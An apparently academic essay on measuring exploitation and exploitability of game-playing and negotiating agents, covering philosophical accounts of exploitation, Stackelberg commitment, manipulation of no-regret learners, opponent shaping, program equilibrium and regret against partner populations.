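The remaining accounts pay more attention to the relationship between the two sides. Vrousalis tests them on a case he regards as exploitation if anything is. Someone finds a person in a pit and could easily get her out, but will help only if she pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis argues that we can recognise this as exploitation without knowing how she fell in or whether society distributes its assets fairly.

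Robert Goodin argues that we have a duty to protect the vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable. For him, exploitation means "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so". This standard does not give a number, and applying it to the negotiation requires knowing whether the agent depends on the partner for something it badly needs. If it does, the partner should not press its advantage, and the baseline is the terms the partner could have offered without doing so. If the agent is a prosperous firm making one sale among many, hard bargaining may be appropriate.

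Critics reply that taking advantage of vulnerability is too common to be wrong in itself. A surgeon earns money from her patients' illnesses, but she does not necessarily exploit them. Valdman (2009) argues in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* that the deepest wrong is extracting excessive benefits from people who cannot, or cannot reasonably, refuse an offer. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) illustrate the point with a desert café that sells water to thirsty walkers at about the price other customers pay. The walkers can hardly refuse, but the profit is not excessive, so the café does not exploit them.

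Valdman's account fits the hiker case better than equal division does. The seller gets only a tiny share of the surplus, but \$1,000 is far more than people normally pay for water. To apply the account to the 39 to 1 deal, we would also need to know whether 39 is excessive and whether the agent could reasonably have refused. Refusing would have lowered the agent's payoff only from 1 to 0, but how hard that would have been depends on what 0 represents, which could be a day without a sale or a week without food.

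For Vrousalis, exploitation is benefiting from dominating someone, and domination means getting someone to act because of the power one has over them. Doctors have power over their patients, but a good doctor doesn't dominate them, because the doctor helps them act for the sake of their health, a reason independent of that power. On this account, an unfair price is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation. The partner exploits the agent if the agent takes 31 because the partner has power over it. But if the agent could easily go elsewhere and accepts 31 out of indifference, the deal is lopsided without being exploitative.

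Richard Arneson objects that using another's weakness does not seem wrong unless the terms are also unfair. A sandwich seller controls something a hungry customer wants and profits from her hunger, but she has no complaint if the price is ordinary. If Arneson is right, an evaluator measuring exploitation always needs a fair division for comparison, whereas on Vrousalis's view even the correct division would not show whether exploitation had occurred.

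### What a payoff matrix leaves out

A payoff matrix lists the gains and losses from each outcome, including what the players get without each other if no deal is one of the outcomes. Given a baseline, we can use these payoffs to calculate partner gain and own loss. Roemer's feudal test is the only standard above for which most of the numbers come directly from the matrix, because what the agent gets with its own assets is what it gets without a deal.

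A payoff matrix does not capture vulnerability, because the zero of each player's payoff scale is arbitrary. The matrix therefore cannot distinguish an agent that would miss a profit without the deal from one that would go hungry. It also shows only that the agent accepted the deal, not whether someone lied to it about the goods.

History can affect what counts as fair even when every payoff stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who will sell her phone for \$100 or more to a buyer willing to pay up to \$200. The Nash bargaining solution sets the price at \$150. But she is desperate for money because somebody burgled her hotel room, and with more time she could have sold the phone for as much as \$1,000. The solution takes her weak position as given, so the price would be the same \$150 if the seller simply had little use for the phone.

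A game's payoffs also leave out what each side deserves. In another of Vrousalis's examples, Ant works all summer while Grasshopper does nothing. Without a deal, Ant would have a welfare of 3 in winter and Grasshopper 2. Ant sells Grasshopper some food at a very high price, which raises their welfare to 12 and 3. Ant has taken nine tenths of the gain but still has less than he deserves compared with Grasshopper. Vrousalis thinks Ant exploits Grasshopper anyway. A theory based on just shares need not agree, but applying it takes more information than the payoffs, which would be the same if Ant had stolen the food.

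### When software does the negotiating

These theories concern people and the institutions they live under, so applying them to artificial agents takes some care. If a program accepts 31 on behalf of its owner, the owner nets 1. The owner also has the needs, rights and history that the theories refer to, so the deal most plausibly wrongs the owner. Berkey, in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation*, argues that an exploitative deal can sometimes also wrong people outside it, as seriously and directly as it wrongs the exploited party.

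Consent is harder to assess here because the owner agreed to use the program but may never have seen the terms it accepted. An owner who knew the program would accept any share above its cost has arguably consented to 31, but one who relied on a misleading description of the program has a stronger case that the consent was invalid.

It can also be unclear who the exploiter is. In earlier work, Ferguson argued that exploiters must gain unfairly and must also believe, or be in a position where they ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other person. If a trained partner discovers by trial and error that an agent accepts 31, the partner's owner may not know. On this account, the owner might gain unfairly without being an exploiter, at least until they learn of the pattern or should have noticed it.

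Taking advantage of a defect in a policy may simply be skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that we do not condemn a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence. The same seems true of playing paper against a program that favours rock, since both sides entered a contest in which each was supposed to look for weaknesses. The negotiation is less clear. Wertheimer's fair price excludes taking special unfair advantage of the other side's decision-making capacity, which could cover a program that wrongly rates a bad offer as good. On Steiner's account, the deal would not be exploitative unless the defect was connected to an injustice, such as sabotage.

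A strict duty to protect defective agents could create moral hazard. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the concern that people may take more risks if others have to shield them from the results. Likewise, a developer would have less reason to repair a defective negotiating program if every partner had to offer it fair terms. An intermediate position allows people to profit from another's mistakes up to a limit. A partner could then keep more than half the surplus when it meets a carelessly built agent, but perhaps not 39 of the 40 units.

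## Who commits first and who can see whose policy

A partner can offer the agent 31 of the 100 units and keep most of the surplus only if it knows, or finds out, that the agent will accept. Partner gain and own loss are calculated as if the agent moved first and the partner saw its whole policy before replying. Many partners know less than that, and sometimes the partner commits first and the agent adapts.

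### What the partner knows

An evaluator can give the partner more or less access to the agent:

- full knowledge of every probability in the agent's policy;
- trial games, as many as the partner wants, against the same fixed policy before the game that counts;
- the history of the current game and nothing else;
- a prior belief, meaning a probability for each policy the agent might have.

Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors plays one action half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If its partner knows the favourite is rock, the partner can gain an average of 0.25 per game by playing paper. If the partner instead thinks each action is equally likely to be the favourite, its expected gain in the first game is zero, whatever it plays. Over many games, the partner can learn the favourite from past play, and its average gain can approach 0.25.

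In a repeated game, history is worth much less than trial games because the partner cannot start again. Suppose that in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the partner believes the agent either always cooperates or cooperates until the partner defects and defects from then on. The two policies look the same until the partner defects. If it first defects in round $k$ and continues to the end, it gets $52-2k$ from the unconditional cooperator and $12+2k$ from the other agent. If it thinks the unconditional cooperator is the less likely of the two, it does best to wait until round ten, when it gets 32 from either. This partner gains only 2 over mutual cooperation when it faces an unconditional cooperator, while a partner that knows the policy gains 20. A single trial game in which it defected early would have shown which agent it was facing.

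Against an agent that does not randomise, the partner could try all 1,024 sequences of ten moves. With 20 rounds there are more than a million sequences, so the partner's success also depends on how many trial games it can play. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) call this level of access grey-box, meaning that the attacker can train against a fixed victim but cannot inspect its weights. They measure robustness by how much training the attacker needs. Their experiments use zero-sum games, and they expect agents trained in positive-sum games to be easier to exploit because such agents may have learned to cooperate.

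An opponent can know an agent's mixed policy without knowing which action the agent will draw from it. An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability loses nothing on average to an opponent that knows those probabilities, but it loses every game to one that sees its chosen action before moving. A developer who publishes an agent's code along with the seed of its random number generator reveals the draw as well as the policy.

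### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other, the follower, sees it and plays a best response. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that the commitment must be absolute, so an announcement is not enough if the leader would gain by going back on it. The table shows his example, with the leader's payoff first.

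| Leader's action | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader a higher payoff whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the follower therefore expects up and plays left, and each gets 1. If the leader commits to down, the follower prefers right and the leader gets 2. The leader can do even better by committing to play down with a probability just above one half. The follower still prefers right, and the leader's expected payoff is close to 2.5.

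In a zero-sum game, the best mixed policy to commit to is the maximin policy, which earns the value of the game. A competent opponent could hold the leader to that value even if the policy were secret, so the leader loses nothing by committing. This holds only if the leader can commit to probabilities. A leader that had to commit to a single action in rock-paper-scissors would lose 1.

In general-sum games, revealing a policy can raise the leader's payoff. In Bach or Stravinsky, an agent known to always play B gets 4 from a best-responding partner, and no other partner would give it more. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent committed to tit-for-tat gets 27 from a best-responding partner, compared with 10 in every equilibrium.

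*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that in two-player games, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as its Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. An agent that leads can match its payoff in any correlated equilibrium for the following reason. When the mediator recommends action $b$ to the partner, $b$ is a best response to the mixture of agent actions the partner then faces. The agent's equilibrium payoff is an average over the possible recommendations, so at least one of these mixtures earns at least that much. The agent can commit to that mixture and get this payoff, provided the partner chooses the recommended action if it is indifferent. Most of the paper's conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

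*Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, by Conitzer and Korzhyk, gives an easier proof using a single linear program. It takes the program for the agent's best correlated equilibrium and drops the constraints that keep the agent from deviating, since a committed agent cannot deviate. Removing constraints cannot lower the maximum, so the agent does at least as well by committing as in its best correlated equilibrium. With this program, the best commitment is also easy to compute from a payoff table, unlike a Nash equilibrium.

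These results assume that the agent chooses its commitment well. Always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is also a commitment, but it earns nothing from a best-responding partner. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders that can commit only to certain sets of actions and choose within the set later. Under some of these arrangements, partial commitment leaves the leader with less than its lowest equilibrium payoff without commitment.

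### When the partner has several best responses

How the other player breaks ties between best responses never affects the agent's payoff in a zero-sum game, but it can in a general-sum game. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, the partner is indifferent between B and S when the agent plays B with probability 2/3.

| Agent's probability of B | Partner's best response | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
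| 0.66 | S | 0.68 |
| 2/3 | B or S | 0.67 to 2.67 |
| 0.68 | B | 2.72 |

Researchers who compute the best commitment usually assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which gives a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The assumption is often harmless for an agent that can still adjust its policy. In the negotiation where both sides name their shares at once, an agent committed to demanding 70 leaves its partner with a net payoff of zero whether or not the partner accepts. The agent nets 40 if the partner accepts and nothing if it doesn't. If the agent demands 69 instead, the partner gains by accepting and the agent nets 39.

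An evaluator has no such freedom, because the policy under test may sit exactly on a tie. The evaluator should then report the agent's payoff under both the most and the least favourable best response:

$$\max_{\sigma\in BR(\pi)}u_i(\pi,\sigma)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{\sigma\in BR(\pi)}u_i(\pi,\sigma),$$

where $BR(\pi)$ is the set of the partner's best responses to the agent's policy. Subtracting each from the agent's baseline payoff gives its smallest and largest own loss.

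Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) study quantal opponents, which make mistakes but choose better actions more often, in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is its expected payoff and a higher $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. For zero-sum games, they report exploitability in the standard sense. For general-sum games, they report the policy's expected payoff against a quantal opponent and against a best-responding opponent that breaks ties in the policy's favour. They do not report the payoff when ties are broken against the policy.

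No policy can beat the strong Stackelberg policy on the second of these scores. Against quantal opponents, however, Milec and colleagues' faster methods matched or beat it in all but one of the types of general-sum game they tested. A commitment designed for a perfect follower may not be the best one for a follower that makes mistakes. If $\lambda=1$ in Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that always plays B gets about 2.92 instead of 4, because the partner goes to the wrong concert 27% of the time. At the tie, a quantal partner chooses each concert half the time, and the agent gets 5/3.

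The payoff of the agent's best commitment could serve as a baseline. Own loss would then never be negative, as long as the opponent breaks ties in the agent's favor, and in a zero-sum game it would equal exploitability. But in the negotiation this baseline has the same drawback as the agent's best equilibrium, because the two sides cannot both reach their baselines.

### When the agent adapts and the partner commits

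If the agent learns from play, the partner can become the leader. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, call one such leader Bully. Bully works out how a best-responding player would answer each of its actions, picks the action with the highest payoff given those answers, and plays it forever. They tested Bully against Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates each action's payoff from experience and usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves at random to explore.

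In one version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both yield and 1 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.5. The Bully strategy always dares in this game. Over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, it averaged 3.375 against a learner with no memory of earlier moves, which had learned to yield except when exploring. The learner's average works out at about 1.48, just below its security value of 1.5. Two of these learners averaged 2.45 when they played each other.

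Bully does not always harm the learner. In a game like the stag hunt, its best commitment is to cooperate, and the learner soon does the same. Bully averaged 2.85 and the learner about 2.95, while two learners without memory averaged only 1.43. Littman and Stone also tested a leader called Godfather, which offers a deal that gives both players more than their security values and punishes any departure from it. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, this produced steady cooperation with a learner that remembered its own last move.

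To resist a bully, an agent has to make bullying unprofitable, which usually lowers its own score too. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looks for the behaviour that punishes the other player enough while keeping the punisher's own score as high as possible.

Testing a frozen copy of a learner would miss its weakness to Bully. A learner frozen at its first move might dare, and a partner could then do no better than yield. We need a separate definition for the learning rule, which says how the agent's policy changes with experience. One option is to compare the most a partner could earn by steering the agent's learning with what it could earn as an ordinary Stackelberg leader. For a learning rule $\Lambda$, this is

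$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\;\frac1T\,\max_{\sigma}\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_j^{\,t}\;-\;V_j.$$

Here $u_j^{\,t}$ is the partner's payoff in round $t$, and the maximum is over all the ways the partner can play the $T$ rounds against an agent using $\Lambda$. The partner's Stackelberg value $V_j$ is the most it could get per round by committing to one mixed action and having the agent best-respond. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls a rule manipulable if a partner can keep a constant advantage per round over this value.

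A partner can manipulate a learner by relying on its memory of the past. In the next table, the agent's payoff comes first.

| Partner's move | Agent plays L | Agent plays M | Agent plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Down | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The partner's Stackelberg value is 0. The partner profits only when it plays down and the agent plays R, but if it committed to playing down more than half the time, the agent would switch to M. Suppose instead that the agent always picks the action that would have earned the most against all the partner's moves so far. The partner plays up for 500 rounds, and the agent plays L. The partner then switches to down. After about 50 more rounds, L's total falls below R's, and the agent moves to R. M would earn 1 per round from the switch to down onward, but its total from the first 500 rounds is so low that it stays below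 R's until the end. The partner earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

Many standard learning algorithms behave roughly like this agent. They are no-regret algorithms, meaning that in the long run they do at least as well as the best single action would have done against the same moves by the partner. The agent in the example meets this standard with its total of zero, since no single action would have earned more. But it would have earned 450 more by replacing R with M every time. With a no-swap-regret algorithm, no such replacement would improve the learner's payoff in the long run. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that the partner of such a learner can earn at most its Stackelberg value per round, plus an amount that vanishes over time. If the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret is enough to guarantee this limit.

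This protection has limits. The partner's advantage can take a very long time to disappear, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, and the protection requires stronger conditions in some games with private information or several moves in sequence. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) notes that a partner can also get about its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by playing a fixed policy. That value is 3.5 in Littman and Stone's version of Chicken, so a learner can have zero exploitability under this definition and still yield to Bully forever. A manipulable algorithm can also benefit the learner, as in the contract settings cited by *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024), where both sides do better when the learner uses one.

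A developer may not know which partners an agent will meet. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) has the learner commit to an algorithm with only a prior belief about the partner's payoffs. In some of these games, no equilibrium gives the learner as high an average payoff as it could get as a Stackelberg leader against the same range of partners.

### Agents that shape each other's learning

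Bully is a simple, fixed policy. A partner can also be trained to influence what the agent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts its policy after each batch of games as if its partner would never change. The shaping partner plays through many of these updates and learns to maximise its total reward over all of them:

$$\max\;\mathbb E\sum_{m=1}^{M}u_j(\pi_m,\sigma_m),$$

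where $\pi_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the agent's and the partner's policies in batch $m$. The partner may accept a lower reward in one batch if this makes the agent more cooperative in the next.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied these learning-aware agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. They first limited the agents to policies that depend only on the previous round, so they could calculate expected payoffs exactly. Even when the learning-aware agents began by always defecting, they developed policies close to Press and Dyson's extortion against naive learners, who ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

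When two of these trained extortioners then played and learned against each other, their policies became cooperative. An extortioner rewards cooperation to some extent, so each pushed the other towards it. Agents also learned to cooperate when trained in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware players, but stayed in mutual defection when the group had only learning-aware players. Meulemans and colleagues explain that agents in the second group could no longer watch anyone learn, so they had no evidence in training that their own behaviour could make a partner more cooperative.

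They use the same idea to explain LOLA, an earlier shaping algorithm that looks ahead to its partner's next learning steps. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked ahead only a few steps, but when they looked ahead many steps, both earned little because each was trying to extort the other. When a new naive learner trained against one of these extorting policies, held fixed, it gave in.

Neural networks with long memories produced similar results. These agents had to infer from play whether their partner was naive or learning-aware. Over a series of games with a naive learner, the learning-aware agent first reduced the learner's defections, then took advantage of its cooperation towards the end.

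Meulemans and colleagues also used a two-player game in which apples grow faster if someone cleans a polluted river. The learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning, yet the naive learners earned more on average than they did with partners trained by other methods. Whether shaping exploited them depends on whether the baseline is a fair share of the work or what they earned with other partners.

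Shaping can also fail when both sides try it. In Chicken, each may act as though the other will yield, which *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) calls arrogant behaviour with catastrophic results. The paper notes that a malicious partner could cause this by using the same algorithm as the agent.

### When both sides can read each other's policy

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the text of the other player's program and then chooses a move. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

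Letting agents read each other's programs changes what a best-response test measures. Two cooperators have a NashConv of 4 in the ordinary game. When each can read the other's program, a partner that changes its program also changes the agent's move, so neither gains by deviating and NashConv is zero. But Tennenholtz also proved a result much like the folk theorem for this setting, so the problem of many equilibria remains.

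Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space is enough to cause defection. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that instead simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies the result, except that with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it cooperates without simulating. This exception keeps two copies from simulating each other forever, and they always cooperate. An unconditional defector earns $1+4\varepsilon$ and holds this agent to $1-\varepsilon$, so the agent has a security shortfall of $\varepsilon$. With our payoffs and $\varepsilon$ no higher than 1/3, no partner program can earn more than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

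Being able to read the partner's code can also be a disadvantage. An agent that reads the code and then best-responds becomes a follower. In Bach or Stravinsky, a partner that knows this can submit a program that always plays S, and the agent gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had by committing to B.

### Stating access and order

An exploitability figure needs a description of whose policy was fixed, who adapted and what each side could see. The table gives this for two of the examples above, using mutual cooperation as the baseline in the prisoner's dilemma and mutual yielding in Chicken.

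| What to state | Unconditional cooperator, prisoner's dilemma | Q-learner without memory, Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The agent's policy | The agent's learning rule and the partner's move |
| What the partner knows | The agent's whole policy | The payoffs, and that the agent learns to best-respond |
| What the agent uses | Nothing about the partner | Its own payoffs in earlier rounds |
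| Trial games | None needed | None |
| Length | 10 rounds | 30,000 rounds, with the last 5,000 counted |
| Ties between best responses | None | None |
| Partner's gain | 20 in total | 0.375 per round |
| Agent's loss | 30 in total | About 1.5 per round |

The description should also state the period for which it holds. If a developer keeps updating an agent after release, an exploitability figure for the fixed policy applies only until the next update. If a partner can influence those updates, the learning rule needs to be tested.

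## Regret against a chosen set of partners

The measures defined so far let the partner follow any policy at all, and in most games nobody can search through every policy. An evaluator can instead choose a reference population, a stated set $\Sigma$ of partner policies, and test the agent against each one. There are three common ways to score the results:

- the agent's worst payoff, $\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma}u_i(\pi,\sigma)$;
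- its mean payoff over the set, with equal or stated weights;
- its regret, the most that any policy could have earned against each partner minus what the agent earned, reported as a maximum or a mean.

### External regret and policy regret

Regret depends on what we assume the partner would have done if the agent had played differently. External regret assumes that the partner would have made exactly the same moves. If the agent played $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and the partner played $b_1,\dots,b_T$, it is

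$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a_t,b_t).$$

Policy regret lets the partner react to the alternative:

$$\max_{\pi'}u_i(\pi',\sigma)-u_i(\pi,\sigma).$$

Suppose an agent defects in all ten rounds against tit-for-tat and earns 14. Tit-for-tat cooperated once and then defected nine times, and no other reply to those ten moves would have earned more, so external regret is 0. But the agent caused tit-for-tat's nine defections. The best policy against tit-for-tat earns 32, so policy regret is 18. The table gives both kinds of regret for four policies.

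| Agent's policy against tit-for-tat | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Always defect | 14 | 0 | 18 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 32 | 18 | 0 |

External regret ranks the lowest-earning policy as the best. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that two tit-for-tat players have external regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though they earn three times as much as two defectors. The no-regret algorithms of the previous section keep external regret low, so they learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

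Policy regret depends on which alternatives we allow. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) compares the player with the best single action, repeated throughout. Against tit-for-tat that action is cooperation, which earns 30, so the defector's policy regret is 16. Liu and colleagues allow alternatives that react to the history and change over time, which raises the regret to 18.

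Reducing one kind of regret can increase the other. In an example from Arora and colleagues, a player who repeats the same action earns 1/2 per round. Switching after two identical actions earns 1, but the player earns 0 in any round that follows two different actions. Always repeating one action is the best long-run plan, but its external regret is 1/2 per round because switching in any round would earn 1/2 more if later rounds were unaffected. Arora and colleagues prove that no player can keep both kinds of regret low in this environment. They also prove that the conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms whose behaviour changes little in response to the last few moves. This result doesn't cover tit-for-tat, which depends entirely on the last move.

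A partner may also adapt between games. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) covers partners that respond to the learner's last few policies. It compares the learner's results with those of the best fixed policy after the partner has settled into its response to that policy. Suppose the agent keeps choosing S in Bach or Stravinsky and its partner has learned to do the same. The agent has no external regret, since choosing B while the partner chose S would earn 0. But if the partner would eventually switch to B in response, the agent's policy regret approaches 2 per game.

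An agent cannot always achieve low policy regret, even against two known partners. Suppose one partner always cooperates, and the other cooperates until the agent defects and then defects for good. An agent that defects from round $k$ of ten onward has a regret of $2(k-1)$ against the first partner and $2(10-k)$ against the second. The two regrets always sum to 18, so the larger is at least 9. Over $T$ rounds the minimum is $T-1$, so regret per round does not shrink as the game gets longer. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict how long the players' strategies can remember past moves. An evaluator who reports an agent's largest regret over a population should also report the lowest value that any policy could achieve.

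### How the ranking depends on the population

In the next table, the population is always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, and regret means policy regret. The fourth agent, the prober, is built for this population. It defects in round one. If its partner defected too, it defects for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperates in round two. If the partner defects in that round, it must be tit-for-tat, so the prober cooperates through round nine and defects in round ten. Otherwise the partner must be always-cooperate, and the prober defects from round three on.

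| Agent's policy | Mean payoff | Worst payoff | Regret against always-cooperate | Regret against always-defect | Regret against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Always defect | 24.7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Tit-for-tat | 23 | 9 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Prober | 29.7 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Among the three simple policies, always-defect has the highest mean. If we remove always-cooperate from the population, tit-for-tat leads always-defect by 19.5 to 12. More generally, let $c$, $d$ and $t$ be the shares of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players. Always-defect's mean payoff minus tit-for-tat's is then

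$$20c+d-16t.$$

Always-defect has a high mean payoff when enough partners in the population never retaliate. It then also does well on mean regret, which always ranks agents in the same order as mean payoff because the best achievable payoff against each partner is the same for every agent. Ranking agents by their largest regret can give a different order.

### Which partners count as exploiters

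Tit-for-tat has a regret of only 1 against an unconditional defector but 20 against an unconditional cooperator, even though the cooperator took nothing from it. The 20 is what tit-for-tat could have gained by defecting against a partner that never retaliates. Regret therefore penalises an agent for not exploiting others, so a developer who minimises it over a population with many cooperators will produce an exploiter.

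One solution is to count only partners that exploit the agent. This requires testing each partner against the agent, because even a partner designed to exploit others can succeed against one agent and fail against another.

A test based on results is more useful. A partner qualifies if it earns more than its baseline while the agent earns less, and the agent's score is its largest loss to any qualifying partner:

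$$\max\{L(\sigma):\sigma\in\Sigma,\;G(\sigma)>0,\;L(\sigma)>0\},$$

or zero if none qualifies. Suppose the population also contains a late defector, which plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. With mutual cooperation as the baseline, the results are as follows.

| Agent's policy | Always-defect's gain, agent's loss | Late defector's gain, agent's loss | Largest loss to an exploiter |
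|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20, 30 | 2, 3 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | −16, 21 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | −20, 20 | −21, 16 | 0 |

The other two partners never gain relative to this baseline. If the baseline is mutual defection instead, always-defect does exploit tit-for-tat, because it gains 4 and tit-for-tat loses 1, but the late defector does not. The evaluator therefore has to state the baseline and the list of partners, and use the same list for every agent.

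Measuring regret against exploiters does not fully solve the problem. Tit-for-tat earns 27 against the late defector, while the best policy earns 30, so its regret is 3. It loses 1 of those points by not defecting in the last round to protect itself, and the other 2 by not defecting first, in round nine, while the partner is still cooperating. The agent's loss relative to a baseline leaves out this missed opportunity in round nine.

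### Where populations come from

The simplest way to build a population is to invite entries. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which programs submitted by other people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat won both. The result applied to the mix of programs that people submitted.

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built a population from 43 programs used in old competitions, 18 of them simple ones that the organisers had included. Each match lasts 1,000 throws. They scored each agent by its mean result minus its "within-population exploitability", the most that any of the 43 programs wins from it. The best program, Greenberg, won by an average of 288 points and lost by at most about 4. Phasenbott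 had the third-highest mean among the ten best overall but ranked seventh because one opponent beat it by 112. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, averaged 201 and lost by at most 46.

To see how much weakness the fixed population left undetected, the researchers also trained eight reinforcement-learning opponents against each program. The best of these won 420 points on average, while the best opponent in the population won 316, so testing against the population revealed about three quarters of the weakness that training revealed. Subtracting an opponent's gain from an agent's mean payoff makes sense here because the game is zero-sum, but in a general-sum game it would combine payoffs measured on two different scales.

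A population can also grow automatically. Lanctot and colleagues introduced a method for this, policy-space response oracles, in the 2017 paper that defined NashConv. It starts with one random policy per player. In each round, it trains a new policy for each player to do well against some mixture of the others' existing policies, adds it to the population, and estimates the payoffs of the new combinations by simulation.

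The choice of mixture affects which partners the set contains. If we start with tit-for-tat in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma and always respond to the newest policy, the first response is the late defector. Each later response begins defecting one round earlier, and the tenth defects throughout. All ten responses pursue their own payoff, but only the first earns more than 30 from tit-for-tat, because the others respond to policies that already defect.

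Measuring regret only within a chosen set of policies can make those policies look more stable than they are. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, distinguish what a player could gain by switching to another policy in the set from what it could gain in the full game. If the set contains only tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, neither player in a tit-for-tat pair can gain by switching within the set, but each could gain 2 in the full game by defecting in the last round. They also warn that a comparison of two ways of growing a set should use the same method to pick the policies tested from each.

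Melting Pot, a test suite for agents trained by reinforcement learning, separates the game from the partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) defines a scenario as a "substrate", meaning the physical world and its rules, combined with a background population of other agents. The tested agents may train in the substrate but never with that population, and they cannot learn during the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Its main score is the tested agents' average return, but it also suggests measuring the background agents' return to show whether the tested agents did well by harming others. Comparing each group's return with a baseline would give an agent's loss and its partners' gain.

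### Duplicated entries

A mean over a population counts a policy twice if it appears twice. With one copy each of the three simple partners, always-defect averages 24.7 and tit-for-tat averages 23. Adding a second copy of tit-for-tat reverses their order, with always-defect at 22 and tit-for-tat at 24.75, although the agents face no new kind of partner. Someone who can submit many entries can therefore change the ranking.

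*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging to prevent this. The method treats the table of results as a game in which two players each choose an agent. It finds the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly across the agents, then scores each agent by how it does against that mixture. In the paper's example, A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A, so all three have equal averages. With a second copy of C in the table, B appears to be the best because it beats C twice. Nash averaging gives A and B a weight of 1/3 each and the two copies of C 1/6 each, so the agents remain tied.

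The evaluator gives up some control in return. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an evaluator may have good reason to disagree with the equilibrium's weights. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), the method may judge agents on only a few tasks even when it has data on many more, and it cannot give important tasks extra weight. That matters if one kind of exploiter is much more common in deployment than the others.

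In general-sum games, the method also requires choosing an equilibrium. In the game where each player picks one of our three simple policies, it is an equilibrium for both to choose always-defect, and another for both to choose tit-for-tat. Against a partner playing always-defect, always-defect scores 10 and tit-for-tat scores 9. Against a partner playing tit-for-tat, always-defect scores 14 and tit-for-tat scores 30.

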